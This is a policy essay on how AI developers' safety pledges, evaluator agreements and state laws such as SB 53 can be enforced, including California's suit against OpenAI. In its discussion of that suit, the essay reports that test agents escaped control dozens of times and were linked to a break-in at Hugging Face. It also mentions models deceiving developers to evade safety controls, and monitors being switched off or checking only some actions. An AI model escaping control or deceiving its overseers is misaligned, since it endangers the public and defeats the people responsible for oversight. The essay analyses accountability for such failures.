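The rule on interviews is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it could discourage Apollo from pursuing leads that only employees can provide. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also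 select the staff Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. This work is useful, but it is closer to engineering support than to an audit. An assessor that helps repair a model also has some stake in finding that the repair worked.

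METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has roughly the access of an internal risk team at Anthropic and "agreed access" at OpenAI, which acknowledged that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Because the evaluator is the same, the difference comes from what each company would allow.

Mother Jones also reports that the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Apollo's four months should allow a much more careful investigation, but they will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI has agreed to the assessment, but the public will not know whether its safeguards passed until Apollo's reports appear.

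### What six companies signed at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four undertakings. Each company will:

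- run robust internal controls on its models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all these teams and make sure the company fixes what they find

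The board committee is the best part of the Accord's design. Embedded evaluators can publicly report a problem, but the Accord makes a named group of directors responsible for dealing with it. OpenAI already had such a committee, and Anthropic's prospectus later listed one too.

Auditors assess only "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer sets its monitoring system to check a tenth of its agents' actions, and the system does so, an auditor can report that it works even if a tenth is far too little. The pledges also set no deadline and don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report.

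Each company picks its own auditor. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim a clean audit after very different examinations. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might reduce the problem over time.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain how it would work. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, though both companies had joined the White House and Seoul commitments.

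### The pledges against the four conditions

| Condition | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff | Not specified |
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves their team members | The company chooses an "independent" auditor |
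| Freedom to publish | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, with limits on what staff tell it | No duty to publish |
| Someone obliged to act | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | A committee of the company's own board |

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Accord, so the Accord's board committee should in principle deal with their evaluators' findings. Together, the Anthropic agreement and the Accord come fairly close to meeting all four conditions. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic selected the evaluator and that the directors who receive the findings have only a moral duty under the Accord to fix any problems.

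### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary arrangements. METR's staff were inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, and few legislatures could have acted that fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". Early agreements also show lawmakers which terms are workable. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions resembles one METR has at Anthropic, which suggests a common standard may already be forming.

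The promises have begun to spread beyond America. In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada and five other countries. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

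Critics fear that such pledges will satisfy politicians who would otherwise pass a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some supporters welcome that effect. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the Accord for avoiding government licensing of auditors and for "quelling some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation". Cato also wants clearer limits on when the government may intervene, and questions how long a voluntary scheme can last.

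OpenAI's agreements give the critics some evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the company presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. They plausibly satisfy the Accord, which does not specify how much access an auditor should have. So OpenAI could use a loose joint promise to claim success after falling short of a stricter one it had made alone. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen the assessors' access.

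Amodei does not treat the pledges as a replacement for law. In an earlier essay he had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. He also opposes a broad federal law that would override state rules, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

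That makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's pledge as an attempt to avoid regulation. But asking for a law is much easier for a company than obeying one, and the law Amodei wants would also bind his competitors. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. METR's staff may be well placed to notice evidence for that conclusion, but Anthropic's leaders would decide whether to accept it.

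## Who can enforce a safety promise in court

An evaluator can report that a developer has broken a safety promise, but only a court or a regulator can order the company to remedy the breach. Anyone who sues needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. Most claims belong to stockholders, customers, investors and public officials, so the people a dangerous model would harm often have none of their own.

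### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's business. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance competing interests. Section 365 sets the test for their decisions, and section 367 limits who can sue over that balance.

Suppose Anthropic's board released a model two months before its testers finished. Under section 365's lenient test, a stockholder would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was beyond all reason. If the directors had read the interim results, discussed a competitor's launch and recorded their reasons, the suit would probably fail. It would have a better chance if they had never asked for the results. The directors' own shares in Anthropic would not normally count as a conflict.

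Even a successful plaintiff would struggle to get money from the directors. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director who has no conflict of interest and fails to strike the required balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Realistically, a plaintiff could at most win an order blocking or reversing the decision, and customers might already be using the model by then.

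Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so 2% would have been $30 billion. $2 million of stock was 24,097 shares, or about 0.00013% of the company.

Anthropic's listing therefore cut the shareholding needed to sue by a factor of 15,000. In May 2026, when the company was still private and investors valued it at $965 billion, the required 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. No venture capital firm owned more than 2%, so even the largest would probably have needed other shareholders to join its suit. OpenAI is still private, and at its October 2025 value of about $500 billion, plaintiffs would have needed $10 billion of its shares.

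Many Anthropic employees probably own $2 million of stock, and 200 members of the public with $10,000 each could combine their shares to reach the same amount. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors acted, so people who buy in after a scandal generally can't sue over it. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for such suits at ordinary corporations, so directors of a company with a public mission have more protection from small stockholders in this respect than other directors do.

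No stockholder is publicly known to have sued an AI developer under section 365. Anthropic and its larger stockholders have a separate right to sue the company's trustees.

### How xAI gave up its status

A suit over how directors balance profit against public benefit also requires the company to still be a public benefit corporation (PBC). Elon Musk's xAI had given up its PBC status by May 2024 without announcing it, and CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. xAI's directors therefore had no legal duty to weigh the public benefit for more than a year before the change was reported. The public had no vote on the change and could not have challenged it.

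Leaving is also fairly easy in Delaware. Since the state dropped its supermajority rule, a company has normally needed only board approval and the votes of a majority of the voting stock, as for any other charter amendment.

At Anthropic, the founders' special share would probably supply that majority alone. But the board would have to approve the change first, so the directors elected by the trust could block it if they had enough votes. At OpenAI, the charity that controls the business must approve any change to the company's mission. Both companies would therefore find it harder to give up PBC status than xAI did, but only because of protections beyond the PBC statute.

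### Contracts and the people outside them

A plaintiff in a contract case generally has to prove that the two sides made a binding exchange, that the defendant broke one of its terms, and that the breach caused a loss. Courts usually award money, though they sometimes order the defendant to do what it agreed to.

A published safety framework will rarely count as a contract, because readers give nothing in return for it and the company usually reserves the right to change it. An outsider can enforce a contract between other people only if the parties intended to give the outsider that right, and commercial contracts often rule this out.

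A hospital might pay for a model under a contract that requires the developer to keep certain safeguards in place. If the developer removed them, the hospital could sue. If a criminal used the same model to harm a woman in another city, she could not sue on the hospital's contract. She might be able to sue for negligence, but whatever the developer had promised others, she would have to prove that it had been careless and that this caused her injury.

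The joint pledges made at Seoul and the White House are also unlikely to be contracts. The companies described them as voluntary, so a company that kept its pledge would have trouble suing one that broke it. METR and Apollo Research are better placed to sue because they have signed agreements with the developers they assess. If Anthropic tried to suppress a report that its agreement allows METR to publish, METR might have a claim. But it would be suing a company whose cooperation it needs, and winning would not oblige Anthropic to fix any problems the report described.

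Musk sued OpenAI over its founding promises, and the case went to trial as a charitable trust claim. He lost because he had sued too late, so the case gives little guidance on whether such promises are binding.

### Deceptive safety claims

A company can be liable under consumer protection law for telling customers that its product is safer than it is, even if it has no contract with them and never agreed to meet any standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and private citizens can't sue under it. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would matter to them, but not that the company intended to deceive anyone.

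The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can get an order and then seek penalties if the company disobeys it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of breaking its promises about users' privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The case shows that a regulator can make a voluntary promise enforceable, though the penalty came seven years after the order.

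On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand internal documents, so the inquiry could produce evidence that outsiders can't get. It could also end without charges.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as an effort to hold them responsible for hiding serious risks from the public. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases mostly concern how a chatbot treats children and vulnerable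 adults, while California's case, filed on 16 November, is about how OpenAI develops its most capable models.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it puts in its released models, and missed weeks of signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

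Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The more specific OpenAI's assurances were, the easier this claim will be to prove. A court can compare a promise of constant oversight with the monitoring logs, but would struggle to test a general promise to be responsible.

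The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a town's air. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing affected a considerable number of people and that the harm outweighed the testing's social value. The claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so California could bring it against a developer that had never made a safety promise.

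Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money it gained unfairly. He is also asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's business and the charity that controls it. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it trains models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

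OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. That reply could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, because a court may ask whether it was unusually careless. It doesn't answer the deception claim, because OpenAI's assurances could be false even if its competitors have the same problem.

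Other states had made similar criticisms without suing over the break-in. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated.

Bonta also has powers over OpenAI because he supervises its charity. MLex (2025) reported that in September 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, he and Delaware's attorney general told its board that the charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this. But his November suit relies on laws that apply to ordinary businesses, so he could bring a similar case against a developer with no charity behind it. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

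### Investors and the prospectus

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, an investor must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. She must also prove that she relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Vague assurances often fail in court because judges treat them as "puffery", general praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. Ortutay notes that Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", was not legally binding, though the company displayed it prominently in its 2004 prospectus. A court could test a more specific claim against the facts, for example if a developer told investors that two employees had to approve all access to its model weights when one engineer could copy them alone.

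A prospectus greatly increases a company's legal risk. People who buy shares sold under it can sue if it contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem, and they usually don't have to show that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they prove that they checked with reasonable care.

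The damages are limited. An investor who bought Anthropic shares in the offering at $83 and sold them at $60 after the company admitted to a false statement could recover up to $23 a share. If Anthropic proved that $15 of the fall came from a general decline in technology shares, the maximum would fall to $8. Someone who bought on the market at $97.17, the first day's closing price, could not recover the part of the loss above the $83 offer price.

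Careful wording also lowers the company's risk. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body". If the trustees turned out to be timid, an investor would have to prove that Anthropic never had that intention. The statement that the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on intent, so it would be easier to prove false if it were wrong. An investor suit over safety would therefore be more likely to succeed if it concerned a specific fact that Anthropic misstated or left out, such as a serious security failure it already knew about.

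These claims also require a financial loss. If a company broke a safety promise, made more money and kept the breach secret, its investors would have nothing to sue over, however much danger the public faced. If the truth came out and the shares fell, the company would have to compensate its investors, who are not necessarily the people it endangered.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors around the time of Altman's dismissal. No charges are publicly known to have followed.

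### Laws that make a framework binding

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required this since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places the heaviest duties on those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

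These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* adds that they must disclose major changes to the framework within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

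California requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count as one, even if nobody is hurt. The state can act when a developer fails to report, whereas a plaintiff under older laws usually has to wait for harm or show that a statement misled someone.

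New York and the European Union have passed laws with some of the same features.

| Law | When it applies | Who can seek a fine | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
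| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a third state law, SB 315, which adds audits. Audits could help with a weakness in California's approach, because an attorney general who can read only what a developer publishes may never learn that the developer skipped a test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

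In Europe the duties come from the AI Act, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter requires a signatory to write a framework, follow it and give the Commission's AI Office reports on its most capable models. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show in another way that it meets the same legal duties. A company that refused to sign a pledge at Seoul had no comparable duty.

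Fines can also be much larger in Europe. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, and has not publicly used it against a frontier developer over a broken safety framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of the report's thirteen contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is an Anthropic trustee. The first accusation that a developer had broken the law came about five weeks after it took effect.

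### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, read the framework as requiring any such model to have extra safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

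Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards applied only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in the model.

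The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for working independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

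The second answer is stronger because OpenAI wrote the rule. If it can settle the meaning of its framework in a report released with the model, outsiders can't know beforehand what it has promised, and the legal duty to follow the framework loses much of its value. A court might well accept substitute tests anyway, since nobody has a better method and judges are often reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule.

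California's attorney general took no public action on the complaint. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it may have been looking into the matter privately. SB 53 doesn't let private citizens sue over a broken framework, so only the government could take the complaint to court.

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. In a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet its legal duties, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in OpenAI's reports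 on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular regulations. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project replied that this framework has no category for loss of control. The missing assessment therefore concerned a danger that had just occurred at Hugging Face.

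Here the public evidence favours the Midas Project. If the May document commits OpenAI to assigning tiers, a reader can check whether the reports contain them without having to judge how autonomous a model is. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. Even if California won on every point, the penalty would be minor. Three reports missing four tiers each would amount to at most 12 violations and $12 million in penalties.

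The attorney general's November suit is the first state case over how a frontier developer tests its models, but it does not bring either accusation as a separate claim under SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier developers. The suit relies on older laws instead. He may have preferred them because they let him seek changes to OpenAI's conduct and the company's profits, while SB 53 offers him mainly fines.

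### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are." A developer that follows a weak framework is safer in court than one that breaks a strong framework. If a hypothetical developer promised outside testers 30 days with every new model but allowed only ten, it would break its framework. If it had promised "appropriate outside testing", ten days might comply. The developer's lawyers would prefer the vaguer promise, although the public would learn much less from it.

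Some developers' actions fit this pattern. Anthropic removed its main promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which made the company easier to defend in court. But it began loosening its policy in 2024, before the law existed, and no public evidence shows that liability was the motive.

Liability can also make companies publish more. The Future of Life Institute attributes the fuller frameworks of 2026 to legal deadlines, and California requires each framework to cover ten subjects. OpenAI's May document covers loss of control and manipulation, which its voluntary framework does not treat as separate categories. But the Midas Project says OpenAI then failed to use the categories it had added, which suggests that a company may publish one framework to comply with the law and follow a different one in practice.

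The threat of fines does not seem to have made OpenAI hostile to the law, either. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to expand SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had opposed frontier AI legislation in the state in 2024. By the time of its request, OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the new rule would require less new work from it than from a competitor that had not started.

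The risk that companies will promise less is greatest when the law punishes only broken promises. A legislature can reduce that risk by setting minimum requirements, such as how much time outside testers must get. Nuisance and negligence claims also help, because a developer can't escape them by making no promises. If Bonta wins on nuisance, a company that never promised to isolate its test environment would have no advantage over one that did.

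### How a breach becomes known

The Midas Project built both of its complaints by comparing published documents. That method does not work when a company skips a security check or quietly withholds computing power from a research team. Outsiders then usually depend on someone inside the company to tell them.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

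Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some of which he had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI said it had never used this power and never would, and it released most former employees from the ban on criticism. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

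These agreements may have delayed public knowledge of other broken promises. Fortune's report that the Superalignment team never received its promised computing power came out the same month as the Vox articles and relied on anonymous sources. An insider who could lose most of her savings by speaking has a strong reason to stay silent, and without her evidence an attorney general may not know there is anything to investigate.

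SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them. Only this part of the law lets private individuals sue. If a safety researcher at Larch told the attorney general about skipped tests and then lost her job, she would first have to show that her report had probably contributed to the dismissal. Larch would then have to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons. The court could order Larch to stop retaliating during an appeal and to pay her legal fees.

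The law's own whistleblower protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a salesperson who overheard a conversation about the skipped tests. But a general California law also protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. Before 2026, that law might not have applied, because a developer that ignored its own framework might have broken no law. Following the framework is now a legal duty, so far more of a developer's staff can report a breach with some protection.

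Anthropic's listing gives its employees another form of protection. Federal law forbids listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An engineer who knew that a safety claim in the prospectus was false could report it to the SEC and might receive an award. She would still risk her standing in a small industry and perhaps the value of her own shares.

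Public officials can also demand information, though a company can resist. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Bonta may get more in court, where a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify.

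Even well-protected employees can report only what they know. If OpenAI first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face, as it says, nobody on its staff could have reported the attack in time to stop it.
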